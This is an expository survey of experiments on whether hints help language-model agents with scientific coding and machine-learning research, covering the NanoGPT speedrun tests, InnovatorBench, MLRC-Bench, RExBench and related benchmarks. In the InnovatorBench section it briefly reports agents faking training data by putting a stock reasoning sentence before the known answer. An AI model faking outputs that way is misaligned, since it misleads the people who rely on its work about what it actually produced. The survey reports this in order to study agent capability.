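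Models also differ in whether they can use a hint. In *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a person who knew the solutions tutored GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 15 problems that neither had solved. The tutor could make general comments, such as that the algorithm was wrong, but could not dictate a fix. GPT-4 solved 13 of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved none. The tutor also pointed out likely bugs, so GPT-4's improvement reflects help with both planning and implementation.

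### Background knowledge for scientific code

The experts in the next two tests mostly supplied knowledge instead of plans. In *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), scientists wrote 80 problems based on research code from fields such as condensed matter physics, quantum chemistry and ecology. They divided each problem into steps and added background text with the facts, formulas and derivations that a step requires. A model solves a problem only if its code for every step passes the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, solved three of the 65 test problems (4.6%) without the background and eight (12.3%) with it. Its success rate on individual steps rose from 26.0% to 35.4%.

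In both conditions, SciCode gave the model the division into steps. Those steps show how to organize a simulation, which a formula for the force between two particles does not. SciCode therefore measures how much background knowledge helps a model that already has much of the plan.

Tian and colleagues took the low scores with background as a sign that the coding itself was hard. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) later showed in *SciCode-Verified* that many failures came from the tests. They found 192 defects that made the tests reject correct programs, including wrong reference answers and choices that the task had left open. These defects affected 58 of the 64 problems they could repair. With the background, GPT-5.5 solved 20.3% of the problems before the corrections and 90.6% afterwards. From the first score, a researcher would have concluded that GPT-5.5 could not implement what the scientists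 described. Hu and colleagues did not retest Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear how many of its failures were real.

The background still helps current models. GPT-5.5 solves 65.6% of the corrected problems without it, 25 points fewer than with it, and Claude Opus 4.8 drops from 78.1% to 57.8%. (These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because the newer set-up lets each step use correct code for the earlier steps.)

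Hu and colleagues examined 31 steps that at least two of three models passed only with the background, to find out what it contributes. Some failures without it came from a missing fact, such as how much momentum a photon transfers when it bounces back. In a problem about trapped nanoparticles, the background derives a formula in stages, and without it the three models produced three different formulas. In another, the task stated an unusual set of equations, but all three models used the textbook version until the background repeated the unusual one. In yet another, the models chose the right method but made small mistakes, such as halving a half-step twice, which the background helped them avoid. The background thus corrected gaps in knowledge, careless reading and coding errors, so the 25-point rise cannot be attributed to any one of these.

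*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 published papers. For each task, scientists could supply up to three pieces of knowledge, such as an explanation of a term, a formula or an example of how to use a software tool. Some of this knowledge comes close to a plan. In a task on predicting drug toxicity, for example, the scientists named a method for turning molecules into numbers and a software library that contains it.

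This knowledge made little difference to the strongest agents, which could run their programs and fix errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 32.4% to 34.3% (two more tasks), while o1-preview's fell from 42.2% to 41.2% (one fewer). The success rate rose in ten of the 17 combinations of model and set-up and fell in the other seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained far more from being able to run and fix its code, which nearly doubled its success rate.

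With the scientists' advice, the share of programs that ran without errors fell in 14 of the 17 combinations, including a drop from 92.2% to 86.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. First, the scientists recommended specialized tools, and the models often used them incorrectly or called functions that don't exist. Without the advice, the models kept to basic tools they knew. Second, models without the advice sometimes wrote programs that ran but achieved nothing, such as one that draws an empty figure. The advice led them to attempt a real analysis, which was more likely to crash. In the V × q model, the advice raised the value of the plan and lowered the chance of building it. The reported scores probably understate these failures, because Chen and colleagues kept only the best of three runs for each task.

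Published scores on these tasks are out of date. The highest on the *ScienceAgentBench Leaderboard*, part of Princeton University's *HAL*, is 33.33%, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Princeton has paused adding new models to *HAL*. A newer test, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, has 70 tasks from researchers' own work, of which GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 completes 63.3%. The tasks are different, but the scores suggest that current agents can do much more of this kind of work than the models of 2024.

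### Why the lesson carries over only partly to research

The contest results show that a correct idea can greatly help a model that can code it. A contest author has already confirmed that the intended solution passes the tests, but in open research nobody may know which idea is correct.

Testing a plan also takes much longer in research than in contest programming. Contest programs run in seconds, so PlanSearch can try 200 of them and use the tests to find one that works. If each attempt took 12 hours, the time limit that Garikaparthi and colleagues set for their research tasks, 200 attempts would take 100 days on one machine. An agent with so few attempts has to choose its plans before seeing any results, so a method that produces more varied ideas but makes the first attempt worse could hurt its performance.

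An agent could avoid some of those runs if it could predict which plans would work. Current agents seem to be poor at this, at least in laboratory science. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), agents predicted the results of real experiments from descriptions of them, and their predictions agreed much more with one another than with the measurements. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium but did not score better.

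Research results are also harder to interpret. A contest program either passes all its tests or fails, but a half-point gain in a model's score from a new training method could be due to chance.

Contests may make implementation look easier or harder than it is in research. Contest programs are short, and even in ScienceAgentBench the reference programs average only 58.6 lines. Chen and colleagues also left out four tasks because the programs took too long to run or were difficult to set up, which are common problems in research. On the other hand, unlike research agents, most of the contest models could not run their code. Tests with pseudocode hints for model training, such as those by Zhao and colleagues, are closer to research conditions because the agent has to change an existing training program and wait for a training run to see whether the change worked.

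## Hints of increasing detail: the NanoGPT speedrun tests

Zhao and colleagues gave their agents descriptions of each speedrun improvement in three formats, from an outline of the code to a short mock paper. They used models from early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer ones.

### Nineteen tasks from one competition

Contestants in the speedrun train a model with 124 million parameters on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Each record builds on the published script of the one before. By May 2025, 21 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

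Zhao and colleagues left out the seventh record, which came only from upgrading the PyTorch library, and turned the other 19 steps into tasks. In each task, the agent receives the older record's script and tries to match the next record's time. Its score, the fraction of speedup recovered, is the share of the time difference between the two records that it makes up. For example, the twelfth record cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. An agent that gets the older script down to 6.3 minutes saves 0.9 of the possible 2.17 minutes and scores 41%.

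The final score weights all 19 tasks equally, although the gaps between records differ enormously. The last task covers a step of only 3.5 seconds, from 2.992 to 2.933 minutes. Saving 1.5 seconds there raises the score slightly more than saving 54 seconds on the twelfth record. Timing noise therefore matters much more in the late tasks. The evaluation organization METR (2026) describes a later submission in which the contributor's machine took 86.74 seconds to reproduce a record of 86.10 seconds. A difference that size would shift the score on the last task by 18 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues reran the human scripts on their own machines, which corrects for slower hardware but not for variation between runs.

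Most of the ideas in these tasks were not new. In an earlier analysis of the speedrun's history, METR (April 2026) found that contestants had taken or adapted the ideas behind nearly all of the first 20 records from existing work. The only invention was the Muon optimizer. A model without hints could therefore have encountered many of the winning methods in its training data.

### One improvement, three descriptions

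DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints in all three formats, and people then checked them. It wrote the pseudocode from the differences between the two scripts and the contestants' notes on the changes, with instructions to explain the main logic and avoid implementation details. It wrote the text description from both complete scripts, explaining what had changed and why it helped. For the mini-paper, R1 also received the other two hints, and was told to write it so that a competent engineer could easily implement the changes. All three hints are solution sketches, since they describe a script that already works.

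The published examples describe the first step, which lowered the record from 45 to 31.4 minutes. This step changed how the model represents word positions, how the learning rate rises and falls, and how much text each training step uses. The pseudocode lists these changes with short outlines of the new code, and the text adds the reasons for each change. The mini-paper has an abstract, an introduction and a results table that includes a 355-million-parameter model, which is not part of the task.

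The longer hints did not always give better instructions. The pseudocode shows how to split the vectors into halves and combine them with sines and cosines, while the main section of the mini-paper calls a "rotate" function without defining it. Some mistakes also remained after the human check. The text hint raises the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 but describes this as a threefold increase, so an agent that relied on the word "threefold" would set it to 0.0045.

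Zhao and colleagues tested six conditions: no hint, each format alone, pseudocode with text, and all three together. They ran four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with five search methods:

| Search method | How it uses its attempts |
|---|---|
| Flat | Makes every attempt from the original script |
| Tree | Keeps making new versions of the fastest script so far |
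| Forest | Does the same, but begins with three different versions |
| AIDE | Begins with three versions, then either improves the fastest or repairs one that crashed |
| Multi-AIDE | Does the same as AIDE, but makes three new versions at each step |

With 19 tasks and three repeats of everything, this came to 6,840 runs. Runs took about ten hours on average, with limits of 20 hours per run and one hour per attempt.

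The hinted and unhinted runs also differed in their instructions. Without a hint, the prompt told the model to think of ideas, break the work into steps and write pseudocode before changing the script. With a hint, the prompt left out these steps and asked only for the finished code. Any benefit from planning first would have gone to the unhinted runs, so the measured gains from hints may be somewhat too small.

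### How much of the speedup the agents recovered

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The next table gives the scores with hints, averaged here over the five search methods.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41% | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| Text | 20% | 7% | 16% | 9% |
| Mini-paper | 16% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
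| Pseudocode and text | 33% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| All three | 36% | 34% | 20% | 23% |

With flat search, o3-mini recovered 40% of the speedup from pseudocode, 22% from text and 17% from the mini-paper. The highest score for any combination was 46% on average, from o3-mini with all three hints and multi-AIDE. This agent had a description of a working method, so the shortfall must come from its code, its settings or defects in the hints.

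DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint, it often left the script almost unchanged and scored about zero. With one, it attempted a complicated change and often made the script slower. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these attempts had bugs. In the V × q model, the hint gave R1 a much more valuable plan, but R1 was much less likely to implement it successfully.

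Results varied widely between runs, especially for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the averages don't show. Zhao and colleagues also calculated an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. On this measure, Claude and Gemini were both close to zero. Claude occasionally produced a large speedup, but its scripts crashed far more often than the other models' scripts. Gemini's scripts crashed less often than most but still recovered little of the speedup, perhaps because Gemini wrote safer code that left out the efficient part of the hint.

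The search method made little difference for the best combination of model and hint. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered 40% to 43% under all five methods, including flat search, which never builds on an earlier attempt. Methods with a repair step did no better than those without. *Prime Agent* (2026) similarly reports that changing the scaffold had little effect, compared with the noise, on the final records of three newer models in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps.

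### What the differences between formats mean

o3-mini recovered about twice as much with pseudocode as with text, and both hints described the same improvement. The extra 21 points therefore can't come from a better direction. They must reflect how the hint was written: how much of the coding it did, how long it was or how clear it was.

This makes a rise measured with only one hint format hard to interpret. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only text hints, they would have seen little or no rise for o3-mini and, under the rule from Garikaparthi and colleagues, would have blamed execution. With only pseudocode, they would have seen a rise of more than 20 points and blamed the choice of idea instead.

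The mini-paper results complicate the obvious explanation, which is help with coding. R1 had instructions to include the pseudocode in the mini-paper too, but o3-mini scored lowest with that hint. Details may have gone missing when R1 rewrote the pseudocode, as they did in the rotation example, or the surrounding text may have distracted o3-mini. The combined hints give some support to distraction. They leave the original pseudocode intact, but adding the text description still lowered o3-mini's score under every search method, from 40% to 27% in the flat search.

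DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It recovered 13% with pseudocode and 7% with text, but 24% with both and 34% with all three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini performs less well with long prompts, while R1 benefits from them. R1 may also have used one description to correct or complete another, as a person would after noticing an error such as 0.0018 being described as three times 0.0015.

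The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no control for length or detail. Two extra arms would be useful: one pairing the pseudocode with irrelevant text as long as the mini-paper, and one putting every detail of the pseudocode into ordinary sentences. If o3-mini did equally well with those sentences, the detail would matter rather than the code-like layout.

Whether pseudocode counts as a plan depends on the record. "Replace the position table with rotary embeddings" is a step in a plan, while the formula for the rotation is closer to implementation. For other records, the plan and the implementation are nearly the same. The eighteenth record lowered one constant from 30 to 15, so any hint that gives the number supplies nearly all of the code. An average over 19 tasks mixes these cases. The text hints are the better test of how much a plan helps, because the pseudocode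 hints also supply a varying amount of the implementation.

Finding the idea usually took human contestants the most time. METR interviewed two people who together had set 25 records. One of them spent about 20 of 25 hours on a record looking for the idea, very little time on the code, and the rest on tuning. One of the two also told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." A solution sketch would have saved them most of their work. The models of early 2025 were given such sketches and still could not reliably write the code, which the contestants had done quickly.

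### An unfamiliar library and a growing script

The twelfth record is an example of an idea that is easy to state but hard to carry out. It replaced the script's attention code (the part that lets the model relate words to one another) with FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool from August 2024. The change made training 30% faster, though METR classes it as a shallow contribution because the contestant mostly switched to the new tool.

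R1 and o3-mini did very badly on this task, and Zhao and colleagues wondered whether FlexAttention was too recent for the models to know. They gave the models material from the blog post that introduced it, including usage examples. R1's score fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's from 10% to 6%. These drops are small, and both scores were already close to zero, but missing documentation was evidently not the main obstacle. The models could not use the documentation to make a working change to a long script, and the extra reading may have got in the way.

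In all the tests so far, the agent started from a human-written script. Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini start each record from its own previous result, with all three hints and multi-AIDE. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second speedup when it started from the human script with only the text hint.

Across the 19 tasks, o3-mini did better on average with all three hints than with the text alone, so the drop probably came from building on its own code. Part of the drop may be due to a mismatch between that code and the hint. The second step introduces the Muon optimizer and the third improves it, so an agent whose Muon barely works is then told how to refine it. An engineer would probably fix the optimizer first, but the hint describes only the new change. Research agents normally build on their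 own earlier work, so the single-step scores probably overstate how well these models would have followed a series of plans.

### When the model already knows the answer

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need the hint if it saw the speedrun's public scripts in training. This probably had little effect on their main results, because agents that recovered less than 20% without hints were not reproducing the records from memory. A vague memory could still have helped an agent understand a hint.

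Memorization is a serious problem with 2026 models. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 about the speedrun, both named specific improvements from the thirteenth, fourteenth and eighteenth records. While working on the twelfth record's script, Opus 4.7 wrote, "Let me apply known speedrun improvements," and started with the fourteenth record's method. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled those in three later records.

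All 19 of the original tasks end at or before the twenty-first record, so a current model may remember the solution to any of them. If it does, a new version of the experiment would show a smaller gain from hints, and the model would look like a better planner than it is. The model could also look like a better programmer than it is, if a text hint lets it recover most of a speedup by reminding it of code it has seen.

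METR discarded its runs from the twelfth record and started again from the seventy-eighth, set in March 2026. None of the models it tested showed any knowledge of later records when asked. This addresses the risk that a model reproduces a script it remembers, but the model may still know the same technique from a paper on another subject.

### What agents did on the speedrun in 2026

By early 2026, getting an idea to run had become much less of a problem. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes ideas in ordinary language, and a separate program has a model write the code and then runs it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 coded their own ideas, more than 90% of the ideas produced a valid result on a task based on the speedrun. A valid result doesn't prove that the code did what the idea described, but it is an improvement on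 a year earlier, when crashed scripts filled much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's search.

The ideas were less impressive. After ten rounds of search, the best script reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the starting script and 2.1 for the best human one. This is 48% on the gap-closed measure, which overstates the result, since the agent made training 1.8 times as fast while people had made it 17 times as fast.

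Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 comparison of agents with and without human ideas. The company ran two agents, one using Opus 4.7 and one using GPT-5.5, on the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. In most sessions the agents could read the methods that human contestants had proposed. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, both ahead of the human record of 2,990. Much of Opus's 2,930-step recipe came from the human proposals.

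In another session, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The contrast suggests that these models could implement, combine and tune other people's methods very well but had trouble inventing their own. This is weaker evidence than a proper hint experiment would give, because the novelty rule withheld hints but also barred useful methods the models already knew. The later successful sessions also built on earlier work, and the staff intervened about 100 times in total.

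Agents working alone from a recent record made only small gains. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and model usage, starting from the 85.56-second script. After careful retesting, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had gained nothing, GPT-5.5 about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer considered roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Results were similar in May on *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, where agents recovered 9.3% of human progress and spent most of their computing on tuning settings. Two of the three set-ups more often considered changing the algorithm, but still tended to avoid implementing such changes.

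Stronger models then did much better without outside ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models on the optimizer track without internet access. The models had information that a better method existed but no description of it. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the best human submission took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These are each model's best runs. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap, which is too little to explain the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

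Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none of the winning methods was fundamentally new. The better models ran better experiments, repeating borderline tests, removing parts that had stopped helping and returning to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change, row normalization, because of bugs in its own code. A solution sketch might have prevented this, since the model would have known that the method was worth debugging.

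These results make a simple split between ideas and coding less useful for the newest models. Fable 5 could both come up with good approaches and implement them, and its main advantage was in choosing and interpreting experiments, which the speedrun hints leave to the agent. Memorization may also confound the comparison, because Prime Intellect's models had different training cutoffs and some may have been trained on more of the relevant papers.

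New directions can still speed up training far more than tuning does. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the main speedrun record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the small model retrieved information about short word sequences. Researchers could use this record to run a new hint experiment on models whose training ended before it was published. They could give an agent the 39.9-second script with either no hint, a one-line direction, a text description or pseudocode. The 33.2-second gap is large enough that timing noise would hardly matter, and the runs without hints would show whether a current agent can find such an idea by itself.

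## Giving agents the published method or a winning idea

Each speedrun hint described one step in a long series of improvements to the same script. Other researchers have tested agents on tasks from many areas of machine learning, giving them the main idea of a research paper or of a winning competition entry. In two of these tests, the agent scored lower on average with the human idea than without it.

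### Taking out a paper's idea and giving it back

Wu and colleagues made the 20 tasks in InnovatorBench from 14 papers, mostly about training language models. For each task, an annotator got the paper's code running, deleted the part with its main new idea, and kept the rest working. This took three days to two weeks per task. The agent receives the remaining code, the data and, for most tasks, at least eight GPUs. It has five to 48 hours to beat the paper's method using any approach.

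The annotators also reran each paper's method and wrote a scoring rule, usually linear, that gives the baseline a score of 0 and the paper's method about 80. A score of 40 means the agent closed roughly half the gap between the two, and a score well above 80 means it beat the paper.

The hint is a sketch of the paper's method. Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed it would get about 80% of the score. They tested the hints on one agent, which ran Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

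The tasks cover six areas. In data construction, the agent finds or writes a training set. In data filtering, it chooses the best examples from a large set, and in data augmentation, it adds to examples, for instance by including written-out reasoning. In loss design, it changes the formula that training minimizes. In reward design, it writes the rule for grading a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In scaffold construction, it builds a program around an existing model.

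| Area | Tasks | Without hint | With hint | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 4 | 25.47 | 15.21 | −10.26 |
| Data filtering | 3 | 30.89 | 16.87 | −14.02 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.73 | 1.00 | −21.73 |
| Loss design | 3 | 12.98 | 22.65 | +9.67 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.56 | 15.06 | +3.50 |
| Scaffold construction | 3 | 36.63 | 21.04 | −15.59 |
| All tasks | 20 | 24.01 | 13.88 | −10.13 |

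Given a description of a method that scores about 80 points, the Claude Sonnet 4 agent averaged 13.88. It scored zero on seven of the 20 tasks and never above 53.12. The agent usually could not turn a correct description into a working result, so implementation severely limited it regardless of the quality of its own ideas.

It is less certain that the hint made the agent worse.

### Averages that depend on one or two tasks

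With the hint, scores fell on nine of the 20 tasks, rose on six and stayed at zero on five. Wu and colleagues list only one run per task in each condition, and many runs either work well or score almost nothing. A single task that works in one condition but fails in the other can change the 20-task average by four points.

Two tasks account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. In one, the agent must write training data that teaches a model to follow people's changing beliefs and feelings through a social situation. It scored 86.34 without the hint and 5.00 with it. In the other, the agent must select the 800 most useful mathematics problems out of 10,000, and its score fell from 81.37 to 29.49 with the hint. On the remaining 18 tasks, the average fell from 17.4 to 13.5.

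The three other models that Wu and colleagues tested without hints scored between 0 and 5 on both of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's high scores without hints may therefore have been partly luck, and a second run without hints might have scored much lower. Treating the 20 tasks as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −21 to +1 points for the average change. A fall is more likely than a rise, but the hint may have had no effect on average.

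The pattern across areas is even less certain. The drop in data augmentation from 22.73 to 1.00 comes from two tasks, because the other three scored zero both times. In data filtering, two of the three tasks improved with the hint, but the third, choosing mathematics problems, fell by more than the other two gained combined. One of the two reward design tasks stayed at zero, so the rise in that area comes from a single pair of runs. Most of the rise in loss design also comes from one task. Scaffold construction is the only area where every task changed in the same direction.

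*MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), a test based on seven competitions from machine learning conferences, has the same weakness. On its scale, the baseline is 0 and the best human entry is 100. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, either no idea, a human idea, or an idea from a separate agent that runs on OpenAI's o1 and reads the literature. The human ideas came from leading papers and top competitors' reports. They report the best of eight attempts at each task.

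| Task | No idea | Human idea | o1's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rainfall from satellite images | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Making a model forget some of its training data | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Recovering hidden triggers in a model | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Merging language models | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Recommending the next product | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Locating actions in videos | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
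| Learning to classify from a few images | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

The rainfall task alone accounts for much of the apparent harm from human ideas and benefit from o1's ideas in the averages. Without it, the averages are −1.6 with no idea, 2.1 with a human idea and 1.7 with o1's idea, so the agent does best with human ideas. Without the forgetting task as well, all three averages are within two points of zero, and the agent does slightly better without an idea than with either kind.

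Performance on the rainfall task probably fell because the human idea led the agent away from a good, familiar approach to one it could not build as well. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did well alone because similar solutions, variants of a standard image-processing network called U-Net, are easy to find online.

The researchers also counted an attempt as successful if it closed at least 5% of the gap. On this measure, ideas helped when the agent had several attempts, and human ideas helped more than o1's. For example, GPT-4o's best-of-eight scores passed 5% on two tasks without an idea and on three with human ideas, because the forgetting task went from a bad failure to a modest success. The human idea lowered the rainfall score from 47.5 to 12.3, but this measure counts both scores as successes.

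So the same experiment can make human ideas look harmful or helpful, depending on whether the researcher averages the scores or counts successes. Under either measure, GPT-4o fell far short of the human result. It closed 3.5% of the gap with ideas from leading papers and top-level entrants, while the best entrants had closed 100%.

### Why a correct method can be hard to copy

Wu and colleagues explain their results by the kind of work each area requires. They argue that loss and reward design involve a lot of exploration, which the hint lets the agent skip. In the data tasks, the agent tries to copy the paper's method exactly but makes small mistakes in its training and inference scripts, and does worse than if it had used the simpler method it would have chosen on its own. They conclude that an agent needs both creativity and coding ability to do research well.

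This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with another of their findings. They describe data tasks as forgiving, because a model still learns something from a training set with some bad examples, and loss and reward design as fragile, because a small error can ruin the whole training run. If coding mistakes were the whole explanation, the hint should have done the most damage in loss and reward design.

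The amount of code the agent has to write may explain the difference better. The largest rise in loss design, from 4.50 to 29.37, came on a task about reinforcement learning for mathematics. In this kind of training, a model often becomes too certain of its answers early on and stops trying alternatives. The paper's remedy is a different loss. The agent could edit only the part of one file that computes the loss, and it received finished scripts for training and testing. Implementing the hint for such a task takes only a few changes to a formula.

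In a typical data augmentation task, the agent may have to run a large model over thousands of questions, check the answers and save them in the right format, then train a smaller model on them and test it. After finding that even the best model could not generate and save the training data correctly, Wu and colleagues added scripts to make these tasks easier. They also describe agents that failed to get a large model to write out its reasoning and instead used a template that put sentences such as "Let me analyze this step by step" before the known answer. An agent trying to reproduce a paper may spend its time on a step it cannot do, whereas an agent working alone can choose an easier method from the start.

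In the V × q model, a step like this lowers q for the paper's method. The agent's own attempts at loss and reward design had averaged about 12 points, so its score could also fall less there.

Some scores may also have fallen because the agent stopped working sooner. On the social-situations task, it worked for five and a half hours without the hint and for only 40 minutes with it, although the limit was 48 hours. The hinted run was shorter on six of the nine tasks where the score fell, and longer on five of the six where it rose. The copied method may have broken early, leading the agent to give up. Or the agent may have followed the steps in the hint and then stopped looking for improvements, in which case the hint would have reduced its persistence without making its code worse. Reading the logs of the hinted runs would help to tell these two explanations apart.

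Some of the fall also came from the agent's choice of what to submit. The agent could have its work scored up to three times before the final evaluation, and the table above gives the final scores. On a task to build a web research assistant, its best score was 20 both with and without the hint, but its final score was 0 with the hint and 16.67 without. The average of each run's best score fell less, by 7.87 points, from 24.54 without the hint to 16.67 with it.

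Two features of the set-up could have affected the comparison. The hinted scores include exactly 5, 10 and 20, as do the unhinted scores, so Wu and colleagues probably didn't apply the usual penalty for opening a hint. The agent could search the web only in data construction and augmentation, so in those two areas it could in principle have looked up the published method even in the unhinted runs. That would help explain why the hint brought no benefit there, though not why the score fell.

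The results could also be quite different with another model. Without hints, GPT-5 scored 92.45 and 87.76 on two scaffold tasks where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.95 and 29.26. But it scored zero on 14 of the 20 tasks, partly because it kept issuing commands in rapid succession after training started, which ended its runs early. Giving it a description of the paper's method would not have prevented this.

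### Hints for an idea the agent already has

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested hints on seven models, with five runs per task. Each of its 12 tasks requires an agent to extend a published experiment in a specified way. For example, one experiment tested whether language models can learn made-up words from definitions. The extension replaces the made-up words with real English words, both common and rare, to see whether an existing meaning interferes with learning.

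The agent always receives the idea, so these experiments test how much of the implementation it can work out, not whether it can choose an idea. An expert first implemented each extension, and the agent succeeds if its code gives the same numbers. Where results vary from run to run, the agent's results must fall within two standard deviations of the expert's average.

The hints have two levels. The first identifies where the agent should look, such as which function to edit or which section of the instructions lists the settings. The second adds a step-by-step breakdown of the expert's solution. The next table gives success rates with OpenHands, a scaffold that lets the model search the files and make many edits.

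| Model | No hint | Where to look | Where to look, plus steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 22% | 13% |
| o1 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 28% |

Telling the agent where to look raised the average by about 11 points. Edwards and colleagues expected the steps to help substantially more, but adding them lowered the average by about two. Only GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with the steps than with the location alone. (The paper's abstract says that the best result with hints is below 44% because the researchers added Claude Opus 4.5 later. An earlier version of *RExBench*, with nine agents, gives a limit of 40%.)

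In aider, a simpler scaffold where the model writes all its changes at once, no model succeeded more than 23% of the time at any hint level. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23% without a hint, 13% when given the location, and 22% when given both the location and the steps. The benefit of a hint therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

A correct hint can do harm, as one task clearly shows. The task extends a study of a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. With OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it in all five runs without a hint, in all five when told where to look, and in none when also given the steps. The steps included using an existing helper function, which the agent used incorrectly. Without that instruction, it had written the same logic itself. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same hint and succeeded every time, so the hint was correct. Both approaches give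 the same result, so the expert's plan was as good as the agent's own, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could implement only its own.

This is much stronger evidence than a single pair of runs in InnovatorBench, because the change from five successes to none is unlikely to be chance and the researchers found the cause in the code.

On another task, which applies an existing test to a model that can also process images, four of the seven models fell from at least 80% with the location hint to 20% or less with the steps. This task alone accounts for most of Claude Opus 4.5's drop from 62% to 50%. When several models fail with the same hint, the wording is a more likely cause than the weakness of any one model. The steps helped on a task about measuring the complexity of programs, where four models in aider went from never solving it at the lower levels to solving it in 60% to 100% of runs. An average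 over 12 tasks hides these large drops and gains.

Even with the steps, no model succeeded more than half the time. No model solved two of the tasks with any hint, although the experts had working solutions for both. Tasks that required changing more lines of code were harder, but the original paper's citation count made no significant difference. This suggests that the amount of programming mattered more than whether the model knew the subject.

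The rates probably understate what the models could do in normal conditions, because Edwards and colleagues did not let them run Python. An agent that can run its code would notice many mistakes. The researchers examined 24 failures in which the code ran but gave the wrong numbers, and 16 needed only a small local fix.

But some of these mistakes would not be obvious to an agent that ran its code. In one case, GPT-5 called a library function incorrectly, and its program then used a default value of zero and produced final numbers identical to those in the original paper. In a real project, the agent or its supervisor could easily have concluded that the new idea made no difference. The benchmark caught the error because the expert already had the correct answer.

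### The same test with later models

ResearchGym is a 2026 benchmark by Garikaparthi and colleagues, unrelated to the software of the same name that runs InnovatorBench. The benchmark uses five papers from 2025, on subjects ranging from splitting scientific text into units for a language model to training robots and game players on generated experience. Each task runs on a single GPU.

Without the papers' methods, an agent running GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In one run it beat the published method on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. The researchers list problems with planning, such as too much confidence in weak ideas, and with managing the work, such as impatience and trouble running experiments in parallel.

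The main agent averaged 0.39 without the method and 0.53 with it. These figures are the agent's score divided by the published score, not the share of the gap between the baseline and the paper that the agent closed. Published methods often improve only modestly on good baselines, so an agent that just got a baseline working would usually score well above zero. The 0.53 average therefore probably includes runs that produced very little.

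The hint seems to have helped this agent somewhat, unlike Claude Sonnet 4 in InnovatorBench. But the tasks and scoring differ, and each result comes from a small number of runs, so this doesn't show that later models make better use of published methods.

Claude Opus 4.5 offers a slightly better comparison because it attempted the same 12 extensions as the earlier models. Without hints, its success rate was nine points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. Hints about where to look raised its rate by 20 points, twice Claude Sonnet 4's gain. About 70% of the programs it wrote without hints ran, but only 42% gave the right result. The high share of valid results in Si and colleagues' speedrun experiment may therefore overstate how often the code was correct.

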